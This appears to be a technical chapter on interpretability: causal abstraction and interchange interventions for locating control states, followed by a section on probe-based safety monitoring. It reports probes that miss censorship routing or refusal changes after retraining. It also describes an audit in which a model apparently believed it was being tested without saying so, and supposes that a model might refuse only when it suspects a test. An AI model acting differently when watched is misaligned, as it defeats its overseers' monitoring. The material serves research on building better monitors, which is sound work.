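A probe can succeed on a state that the network never uses. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. The researcher writes down a simple model of the computation, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks that changing one of those parts has the same effect as changing the matching variable. The test seems well suited to control states because the simple model can specify which payload a state acts on and what it does to that payload.

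### Intervening before and after translation

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables and mechanisms, which are rules that compute one variable from others. The selector $y = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$ is a small causal model with three inputs and one output. An intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. For example, setting $s$ to 0 keeps it at 0 regardless of what would normally determine it. A neural network is also a causal model, usually with one variable per neuron.

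Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simple model. One function, $\tau$, translates the network's states into values of the simple model's variables. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ in some chosen set,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

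On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and then runs the simple model.

Suppose a network stores the selector's payloads in two neurons, $n_1 = a + b$ and $n_2 = b - a$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 7$, the neurons hold 10 and 4. To set $a$ to 5, the researcher converts the neuron values (10, 4) into the payloads (3, 7), changes the 3 to 5, and converts (5, 7) back into (12, 2). With $s = 1$, the network then outputs $(12 - 2)/2 = 5$, matching the simple model with $a = 5$. Changing only one neuron would not have worked. For example, on another input with $a = 5$ and $b = 2$, the first neuron holds 7, and copying that 7 over the 10 changes both payloads, to 1.5 and 5.5.

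*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable. To establish that, the researcher must also assign each variable its own part of the network, with no overlaps. In the example, this is possible only after a change of coordinates by a function called the alignment map. Here the map is a 45° rotation, apart from a scaling factor.

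### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right coordinates of a trained network in advance. Distributed alignment search learns them by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the swap as

$$\hat{h} = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h^{\text{base}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h^{\text{source}})\big)$$

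The base is the input that the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. $\mathcal{A}$ is the alignment map, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $\mathcal{A}$ to make the network's output after the swap match the output that the simple model gives for each pair of inputs. The map is usually a rotation, and the variable occupies a few directions of the hidden state, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) calls a low-rank subspace.

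Researchers score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the simple model's. A high score can mean little for a control state that rarely changes. If a gate closes on 5% of tokens and the researcher pairs tokens at random, both tokens have the same gate value 90.5% of the time. Swapping equal values should not change the output, so an alignment that never swapped anything would score at least 90.5%. Researchers can avoid this by using only pairs with different gate values. *PLOT* (2026) notes that even then, a high score supports the match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

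### Swapping the selector's inputs

The base input has $a = 3$, $b = 7$ and $s = 1$, so the selector outputs 3. The source input has $a = 5$, $b = 2$ and $s = 0$, so the selector outputs 2. The table shows what happens when some of the source's values replace the base's.

| Taken from the source | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| $a$ | 5 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
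| $b$ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| $s$ | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| $b$ and $s$ | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Swapping in the source's $a$ changes the output to 5, the source's value. Swapping in its $s$ changes the output to 7, a value the base already held but did not output. This identifies $s$ as the control signal, because swapping $s$ alone only changes which of the base's own values is output, while swapping a payload can bring in a value from the source. A fractional $s$ blends the base's values, so the output still lies between 3 and 7 and doesn't depend on the source's payloads.

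The two original runs alone don't show that the network uses the selector $s$. Their outputs, 3 and 2, are each the smaller of the two payloads, so the network might be computing a minimum and ignoring $s$. Swapping $a$ would give 5 under either explanation, but swapping $s$ distinguishes them, because a network that ignored $s$ would still output 3.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, demonstrate the same problem with images of digits whose ink colour tracked the digit's size. Their networks made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with labels based on its shape 26% of the time. To address this, they keep a list of candidate causal models, run an intervention for which two candidates predict different results, and discard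 those that predicted the wrong one. They stop when no intervention within a set resource limit could distinguish the remaining candidates.

The pattern in the table depends partly on the choice of variables. If the researcher rewrites the selector as $y = b + s\,d$, with $d = a - b$, the base has $b = 7$ and $d = -4$, and the source has $b = 2$ and $d = 3$. Swapping $s$ still gives 7. But swapping $b$ gives −2 and swapping $d$ gives 10. Neither number appeared in either run, so $b$ and $d$ don't behave like payloads.

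A product of two real numbers, $g \cdot x$, has no such pattern. If the base has $g = 0.5$ and $x = 8$, the output is 4, and if the source has $g = 0.25$ and $x = 20$, the output is 5. Swapping $g$ gives 2 and swapping $x$ gives 10. Each swap only rescales the output, so the results don't distinguish one factor from the other. The pattern returns if $g$ can only be 0 or 1, because changing $g$ from 0 to 1 then always makes the output equal to the base's own $x$. Interchange interventions can therefore identify a switch, but not a control signal in a product where neither factor has a special role.

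### Inheriting content from a role

A version of the selector arises when a language model completes a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) compares models with an algorithm that has one internal variable for the order of the names. This variable records whether the first or second name is repeated, and the algorithm outputs the other name. Here the second name is repeated, so the algorithm outputs the first. The names are the payloads, and the order variable is the control signal.

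Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state can inherit content from this kind of role. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, in this case that some states stand for "Juana" and "Kristi". The order variable gets its content from its place between the inputs and outputs. It meets Harding's three criteria because it carries information about which name was repeated, the algorithm uses that information, and forcing the variable to the wrong value would produce the wrong name. Whatever part of the network matches the variable inherits the same content.

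If this is right, a control signal can have content because of its control role, which contradicts the strong version of the thesis. But the account doesn't determine which kind of content it has. The content could be a description of the sentence ("the second name came up again") or an instruction ("answer with the first name"). The same causal model fits both readings, as well as the view that the variable is only a switch.

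Inheritance also depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows. Geiger and colleagues describe a variant of their circuit for comparing two shapes and two faces. The variant computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and it stores whether the shapes match in a variable that nothing else uses. With a suitable map, it still counts as implementing the original circuit, in which the answer depends on separate results for the shapes and the faces. To imitate a change to the result for the shapes, the researcher has to overwrite the unused variable and also rewire the step that computes the answer. Geiger and colleagues accept that an operation on the circuit, not a state of it, then carries the content. This is a strange result for a control signal, because the stored variable controls nothing when the circuit runs normally.

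### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that without any restriction on the alignment map, the problem is general. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
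4. The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets an arbitrary map recover the whole input from a hidden state. After a swap, the third condition lets the map send the mixed values to a state that makes the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, as a huge lookup table.

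Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They tested the name-order algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a flexible non-linear map. In models with random weights, the search found an alignment with 100% accuracy at every size. It also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training started. A control variable can therefore pass the test in a network that hasn't learned the task.

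These results go further than the theorem, since the untrained networks do not meet its fifth condition. However, a map that exists in theory may be hard to learn. In a smaller network, the researchers tested an algorithm that copies the first input and then computes the answer. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every map they tried, probably because even their non-linear map was too small.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This fits the intuition that the linear map was finding something the model had learned. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They point out that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that linear maps, too,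 may compute part of the algorithm. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a very complicated map, because such a map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which requires the network itself, rather than the map, to give the right internal state the right value.

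Generalisation is an especially good requirement for control states, because a selector should work the same way whatever its payloads are. An order variable that works only for the names used to train the map is a poor selector. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their non-linear map failed. Researchers who claim to have found a control signal should therefore test it on payloads they didn't use in the search.

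### Parasite features

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Suppose a network writes "is" when one of its internal numbers is negative and "are" when it is positive. It also has an inert neuron, which doesn't affect the output. This neuron's value is −2 for a masculine subject and 2 for a feminine one. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are (−1, −2) and (−1, 2). A researcher takes the state for "the man" and replaces only its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of "the woman". The states differ by (0, 4), whose component along the diagonal is (2, 2). Adding this to the state for "the man" gives (1, 0), so the network writes "are".

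The subject's gender now appears to control the verb's number, although the network never uses gender for this. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call this a parasite feature, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that linear maps can create such features if the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can do so under stricter conditions. They also found an actual case of the false link between gender and number in Pythia 1B.

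A spurious match is harder to recognise when the proposed variable is plausible. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to more than 9, so the tens digit goes up by one. A variable for this carry would be a natural control signal, because it selects between two possible tens digits. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes it as a variable that language models might use. Searches using rotations didn't find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a search using a slightly more flexible linear map did.

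Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the model uses the variable they found. Deleting the two relevant directions lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random directions had almost no effect either. This isn't conclusive, because other parts of the model may have compensated. More tellingly, the researchers could use the direction that detects carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry never does. The direction that separated the inputs was also at right angles to the one that changed the output. In genuine verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

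### States that a network never reaches

Swaps can also create hidden states that no input would produce. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including distributed alignment search, move states away from their natural distribution.

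This does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But it can also activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. In their example, a unit adds the first two entries of a state, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so the unit outputs zero for both, as it does for class B. To turn a class B state into class A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes and gets (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now outputs 0.5, which is enough to change the network's decision to A. The intervention gives the expected answer through a unit that never contributes to it naturally. A swap that looks harmless in one context may also change the network's behaviour in another.

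Swapping a control signal is particularly likely to mislead when the signal depends on its payloads. Suppose the selector network sets $s$ to 1 whenever $a$ is smaller than $b$, so that it always outputs the smaller number. Both of the original runs fit this rule. Swapping $s$ now produces 7, the larger number, which the network would never output by itself. The result still correctly shows what $s$ does, but it is a poor guide to how later components behave, because they have only ever received the smaller number.

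Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily the search relies on hidden pathways. They added pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew exactly which interventions used them. When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful swaps in a task about "he" and "she" worked mainly through the added pathways. For verb agreement, the share was 0.2–7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Because Liu and Chen added the pathways themselves, these figures don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

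The distance between swapped and natural states did not reveal the problem. In the pronoun task, swaps that succeeded for the wrong reason tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes. A better check keeps later neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside that range.

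But the check caught at most 2.6% of wrong successes when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its normal range. This limitation matters for control states because, after a swap, a gate's value and its payload may each be ordinary while their combination is new.

Researchers can reduce the risk by penalising unnatural states during the search. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen penalised unusual activity in later layers. In the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied on visible planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they barred the search from the part of the state that carried the information, the penalty made false successes less common but didn't eliminate them, and the swaps that still succeeded worked almost entirely through the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues instead train the alignment to keep swapped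 states close to the average natural state with the intended values, but they warn that hidden pathways could still exist.

### Why the criterion still needs decoding

Causal abstraction is better seen as a constraint on decoding than as a replacement for it. The function $\tau$ is a decoder that translates hidden states into values of named variables. For a variable that occupies a linear subspace, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes the abstraction as the readout of that subspace. Unlike an ordinary probe, $\tau$ also has to fit what happens under interventions.

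An interchange intervention on its own only requires choosing what to replace, not translating the state into a named value. Swaps alone could therefore show that $s$ selects between $a$ and $b$, but not what makes $s$ equal 1.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* notes that researchers also typically need to specify the simple model in full before they start. The test can provide evidence against a proposed model, but it doesn't produce a better one. Khanzadeh and colleagues show that when the right model wasn't among the candidates, because the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, their procedure could certify false predictions about that unit with no sign of a problem. A further check with 20 random interventions exposed 69% of these faulty certificates.

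The test also doesn't determine what a variable should be called. In the sentence about the mango, the order variable might mean "the second name came up again" or "the first person named is the recipient". The variable would have the same value under either label for every sentence of that form, but different values for "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi was given it by", where the second name comes up again but the recipient is Kristi, the second person named. To choose between the labels, the researcher has to decode the variable's value on sentences like this one.

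The most useful interventions distinguish between a component's possible roles. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which operation a component performs, then predicting which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. If a gate erases a memory, closing it should remove the influence of the memory's contents without affecting components that don't depend on the memory. If the gate instead signals the end of a sentence to other components, closing it should change their activity even when the experimenter keeps the memory fixed.

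### A complete description of a control state

A complete description of the gate that closes at full stops would start with the decomposition, identifying the gate's coordinates, the memory it multiplies and the kinds of text to which the description applies. It would then give the gate's effects at different values, including its effects on memories not used to find the gate. It would also cover any component that receives the gate's value by another route.

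Researchers would have to include what closes the gate in their description, and they would check this on new text. They would also report whether their swaps created unnatural combinations of gate and memory, and which alternative descriptions their interventions had not ruled out.

With all this, someone could predict what the gate will do in a new text and what would happen if an experimenter forced it open or shut. They still couldn't conclude that closing at "Dr." is a mistake, because that depends on a standard of correct functioning, such as what training selected the gate to do. Interventions on the finished network don't provide such a standard.

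## Monitoring safety-relevant behaviour that runs through control pathways

In safety monitoring, the developer decides which behaviour is unacceptable, and the monitor only has to warn of it. The simplest way to monitor hidden states is with a content probe, which classifies the input, for example by whether its topic is politically sensitive or whether a request is harmful. How well the probe's output predicts the model's behaviour depends on how the rest of the network uses that content.

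Developers increasingly need such monitors. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) also explains that checking every query with a second language model can double the cost of running the first, while a probe adds almost no cost because the model has already computed the activations.

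### Predicting a control state from earlier states

Probes can predict control states because a network computes each one from earlier states. Anyone who has a token's vector and the router's weights can work out which expert will run, and a suitable probe can learn to do the same. Predictions further ahead are harder. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, probes predicted the next layer's top expert with at most 75% accuracy. A probe that reads only the prompt also can't use information that arrives later, such as a search result or the model's own first sentence.

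This argument is a reason to use probes that predict the control state rather than content probes. Suppose $t$ is 1 if a question is politically sensitive, $u$ is 1 if it is in Chinese, and the model repeats official propaganda only when both are 1. The control state is then $c = t\,u$. If half the sensitive questions are in Chinese, a perfect probe for $t$ flags all of them, but only half lead to propaganda. A probe trained to predict $c$ could be right every time, because the earlier states contain both $t$ and $u$.

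Now suppose that further training changes the later layers so that $c = t\,(1-u)$, and the model repeats propaganda only in English. The probe for $t$ is as accurate as before, so its accuracy does not reveal the change. The probe trained on the old $c$ is now wrong about every sensitive question.

### Four models that recognise the same topics

Censorship in language models is a good real-world test because models from different developers answer the same political questions very differently. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish 24 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China from 24 matched prompts on other subjects. Human reviewers labelled 128 answers to Chinese-language prompts, 32 from each of four models, and could give an answer more than one label.

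| Model | Probe accuracy | Most common kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda 94%, accurate 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Propaganda 78%, evasion 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate 88%, refusal 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasion 59%, accurate 34% |

The probes had to classify a topic they hadn't seen in training. For example, a probe trained on Tibet, Hong Kong and three other topics had to recognise questions about Tiananmen. This precaution was necessary because there were only 48 prompts and thousands of dimensions. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also scored 100% on their training prompts, but only about 50% on new ones.

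The accuracies are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Average accuracy over a range of layers fixed in advance is lower, at 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. The sample is also so small that 99.0% seems to correspond to a single mistake. Even the lower figures are well above chance, in models that mostly answered accurately or evasively.

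Suppose a monitor recognised every sensitive question and predicted each time that the model would not answer accurately. On Frank's figures, it would be right 97% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 66% for Phi-4-mini and 12% for GLM-4-9B. An auditor who knew only the probe accuracies could not tell these cases apart.

This comparison is between models, so it doesn't show that the same content leads to different behaviour within one model. Someone who monitors only Qwen2.5-7B might find a topic probe adequate, since nearly every sensitive question in the sample led to propaganda. The comparison is more worrying for a developer who keeps the same monitor while retraining the model, because training could change the answers and leave the topic just as easy to detect. The probes and the reviewers also used different prompts, so we can't tell from the figures whether the probes' few mistakes coincided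 with unusual answers.

### An attention head that output scores miss

In a second paper, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that turn a sensitive topic into a refusal. The most detailed results are for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Frank used pairs of similarly worded prompts, one sensitive and one not, and first ranked the heads by direct logit attribution. This score measured how much more a head favoured refusal words over an ordinary answer when the prompt was sensitive than when it was not.

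Frank eventually identified head 17 in layer 17 as the most likely starting point, but it ranked 149th on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. It supplied less than 1% of the total. An auditor who examined the top 100 heads would have missed it both times.

Frank calls this head a gate because its state affects whether later components begin to act, although it adds a vector to the residual stream rather than multiplying a payload.

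Two interventions implicate one head. The first was an interchange test. The model assigns the ordinary answer a lower probability after the sensitive prompt than after the matched ordinary prompt, and the test measures how much of this gap depends on the head. Replacing the head's state on the sensitive prompt with its state from the ordinary one closed 1.13% of the gap. The reverse swap produced an effect equal to 0.34% of the gap. These effects are tiny but unlikely to be due to chance. When Frank randomly reversed the signs of the measured effects 10,000 times, the combined score never reached the observed one.

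The second test removed the head's output and measured how strongly six later heads promoted refusal. The score fell for five of them, in one case by 0.028 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.037). The later heads therefore depend partly on the earlier one, which helps explain why the earlier head's direct contribution is a poor measure of its importance.

These results don't identify a single controlling component that a monitor could watch. Almost 99% of the gap remained after the first swap, so most of the difference must involve other components or combinations of components. Frank ran the interchange test on only ten heads, chosen by an earlier screening test, and some of the other 1,142 may matter more. MLP layers account for about 23% of the direct attribution, and Frank hasn't yet broken their contribution down into features.

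The order of events is more useful for designing a monitor. The signal that a prompt is sensitive forms in layers 15 and 16, just before the candidate head acts, so a topic probe there measures activations before this part of the routing has happened. The probe could still predict the outcome if it also picked up the other information that later components use, but training it on topic labels does not select for that information.

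Frank acknowledges limits to the findings. He ran the full set of tests on only three models and screened nine others. The interchange and removal tests measured internal scores and the probability of a set answer. A change in these measures doesn't guarantee a change in the text a model writes, and Frank tested written text separately. The experiments cover only political censorship and harmful requests. Flattery, privacy protection and limits on tool use may work differently.

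### Harmful requests and refusals

The distinction between a topic and a response also applies to harmful requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models encode harmfulness most clearly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal most clearly slightly later, at the end of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. A model may encode a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

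Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. It refuses 45 of those and complies with 5, and it also refuses 20 harmless requests. A perfect harmfulness probe flags all 50 harmful requests, but the model complies with only 5 of them. A perfect refusal probe detects all 65 refusals but doesn't distinguish the 45 justified ones from the 20 unjustified ones. Together, the probes identify the 5 requests that are harmful but not refused.

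Whether a developer needs the second probe depends on what the alarm is for. If the aim is to block harmful requests, it doesn't matter whether the model would have refused them. Zhao and colleagues built such a filter, Latent Guard, from the model's own representation of harmfulness. It performed as well as or better than Llama Guard, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. This is good evidence for using content probes to catch harmful content. A developer who wants to know whether the model's safety training still works also needs to know about refusals.

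### Training probes on behaviour

One obvious remedy is to label each training example by what the model went on to do. In the example with $c = t\,u$, a probe trained on such labels would combine topic and language, even if no researcher had thought language was relevant. The evidence that this works is indirect. Sadeghi and Becker used labels based on a model's own answers to find a direction that made the model decline more often, which suggests that such labels can pick out states that affect behaviour. They didn't test the direction as a safety monitor.

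The choice of behaviour to label also matters. None of Frank's four models responded mainly by refusing, so a probe trained to predict refusals would have missed most of the propaganda and evasion.

A probe trained on behaviour can also end up detecting the topic instead. Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly all sensitive questions with propaganda, so a probe could score well by detecting either the topic or the behaviour. Developers therefore need examples in which the two don't match, both for training probes and for choosing between them. Klein found that choosing probes by their accuracy on such examples usually made them less sensitive to the wrong property, with little loss of overall accuracy. Retraining can make even a good behavioural probe outdated, as it did the probe for the old $c$.

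### Regular tests with interchange interventions

Interchange tests could reveal when a monitor has become outdated. Frank recommends that audits combine ordinary behavioural tests with interventions that separate topic detection, routing and output. Frank also warns against assuming that the same heads will do the routing in the next version of a model. Nobody has yet shown that such audits catch failures that other tests miss.

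An auditor could begin testing a content probe with pairs of prompts that give the same probe reading but lead to different behaviour, then swap the states of suspected control components within each pair. If a swap changed the behaviour but not the reading, the auditor would have found a route by which behaviour can change without the probe detecting it. The result would also indicate where to place a second probe.

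Testing each head in Qwen3-8B in both directions on 120 pairs would take about 276,000 modified runs, compared with 2,400 for ten heads. Auditors therefore have to choose candidates in advance, and direct logit attribution, one of the methods that takes the least compute, would have given Frank's candidate a low priority. An audit also covers only the prompts in it. Its results can be a reason to trust a probe less, but they can't be used to detect a problem in a particular conversation while it is happening.

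### Keeping a record of routing decisions

A developer can instead build the model so that its routing is easier to inspect. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, give the routers of a mixture-of-experts model a small shared memory that the experts can't read. In each layer, the router computes its scores from both the token's ordinary vector $x_\ell$ and this memory, $s_\ell$:

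$$z_\ell = W_x^\ell x_\ell + W_s^\ell s_\ell + b^\ell$$

After each layer, the model adds a learned update to the memory and limits every entry to the range from −5 to 5. The system records the actual change, $\Delta s_\ell$. For example, if an entry is 4 and the proposed update is 3, the new value is 5 and the recorded change is 1.

The memory is the sum of these changes, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each layer contributed to the memory's preference for one expert over another. For experts $a$ and $b$ in layer $L$, the preference is

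$$(W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L}(W_{s,a}^L - W_{s,b}^L)\cdot \Delta s_\ell$$

Suppose the difference between the two experts' weights is $(1, -1)$ and three earlier layers wrote $(2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The memory is $(3, 2)$, which favours expert $a$ by 1. The first layer contributed 2 to that margin, the second −1 and the third 0.

Javat and Kazakov tested the design in two families of models with about 1.4 billion parameters, training three copies of each. The memory added less than 1% to the computation, and perplexity changed by 0.2% or less on average. The routers relied on the memory, since removing its contribution to a single decision changed which two experts ran in 87.6% of cases in one family and 69.9% in the other. More than 90% of the memory's contribution, in absolute value, came from changes made before the most recent one, so an auditor who checked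 only the previous layer would miss most of it.

Probes on the memory were also better at predicting which expert would score highest four or eight layers later. Their accuracy was 19.4 percentage points higher in one family, and 12.2 in the other, than that of probes on a version that kept only the latest update. This supports the argument that control states can be predicted from earlier ones, and it suggests that architecture can make the prediction easier.

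However, the record is exact only for the memory's share of the decision. If the memory scores expert $a$ 1 higher than $b$, but the ordinary vector scores $b$ 3 higher than $a$, then $b$ runs, and the record correctly explains only why the memory scored $a$ higher. Javat and Kazakov acknowledge that the record isn't a complete causal explanation. They found that a gradient-based score better predicted the effect of suppressing an update, and that existing methods could recover related information from ordinary models.

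The record also doesn't include meanings for the memory's entries. An auditor can use it to trace a routing decision to an earlier layer without decoding anything, but needs other evidence to learn what prompted that layer's update or whether the chosen expert contributes to unsafe behaviour. Javat and Kazakov tested small models on routing, language modelling and general ability, so it is still unknown whether the record would help with a safety problem.

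### Monitors that translate activations into text

A monitor that describes an activation in words doesn't need a list of labels, so it may pick up a state that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In five such cases, the descriptions referred to the other language well before the model wrote in it. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

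A probe for the language of the prompt would have correctly classified it as English and given no warning. The useful state was closer to a control signal, because it helped determine the language of the reply. It also seems to have had descriptive content, since the model's apparent assumption about the user could be false.

The same audit found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. If a model refused a harmful request when it suspected a test and complied when it didn't, a content probe for harmfulness would give the same reading both times, so it wouldn't reveal the change in behaviour. Researchers can't check descriptions of this belief directly, but as expected, testing came up in them more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

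The descriptions can also be wrong, and sometimes include details that aren't in the text, such as a particular king when the text mentions only the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. In their rhyming example, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, made related edits, and used the difference to steer the model. Even when the steering was strong enough, it worked only about half the time.

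This method may be especially likely to miss control signals. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the activations' variance. A signal that determines whether the model refuses may account for very little of the total variance, so a description could leave it out and still earn a high reward. Researchers could test this by changing a known control signal and checking whether the description changes.

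Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on methods for translating internal activity into text, but that these methods aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, the methods' descriptions are better treated as leads for investigators to check than as grounds for concluding that a model is safe.

### When a content probe is enough

A content probe is enough when the developer wants to detect the content itself. A filter for harmful requests is the clearest case, provided the probe is accurate on the requests the model actually receives, including disguised harmful ones.

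A content probe can also serve as the first stage of a larger system, where it reads every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that combinations of probes and classifiers can lower both cost and error rates. The unwanted behaviour must be rare in the conversations the probe doesn't flag, because the second monitor never sees them, but it doesn't have to be common in the ones it does flag. If a model gives misleading answers only on political topics, for example, a topic probe is a suitable first stage even if most political answers are accurate.

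A content probe can warn of behaviour without a second monitor only if the content nearly always leads to that behaviour in the model being monitored. Developers can test this by keeping the content the same while varying the language, the framing, the user's apparent identity and any signs that the model is being tested. If the behaviour changes but the probe's reading doesn't, they need either a probe that also reads the relevant control state or a monitor on the output.

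They also have to repeat the test after any training that could change the routing. Checking the probe's accuracy on its original labels isn't enough, because training can switch a model from accurate answers to propaganda without changing how well it recognises the topic. The probe also has to read the hidden states late enough. If a web page the model opens halfway through a task can change what it does with the user's request, the monitor needs to read the hidden states again after the page arrives.
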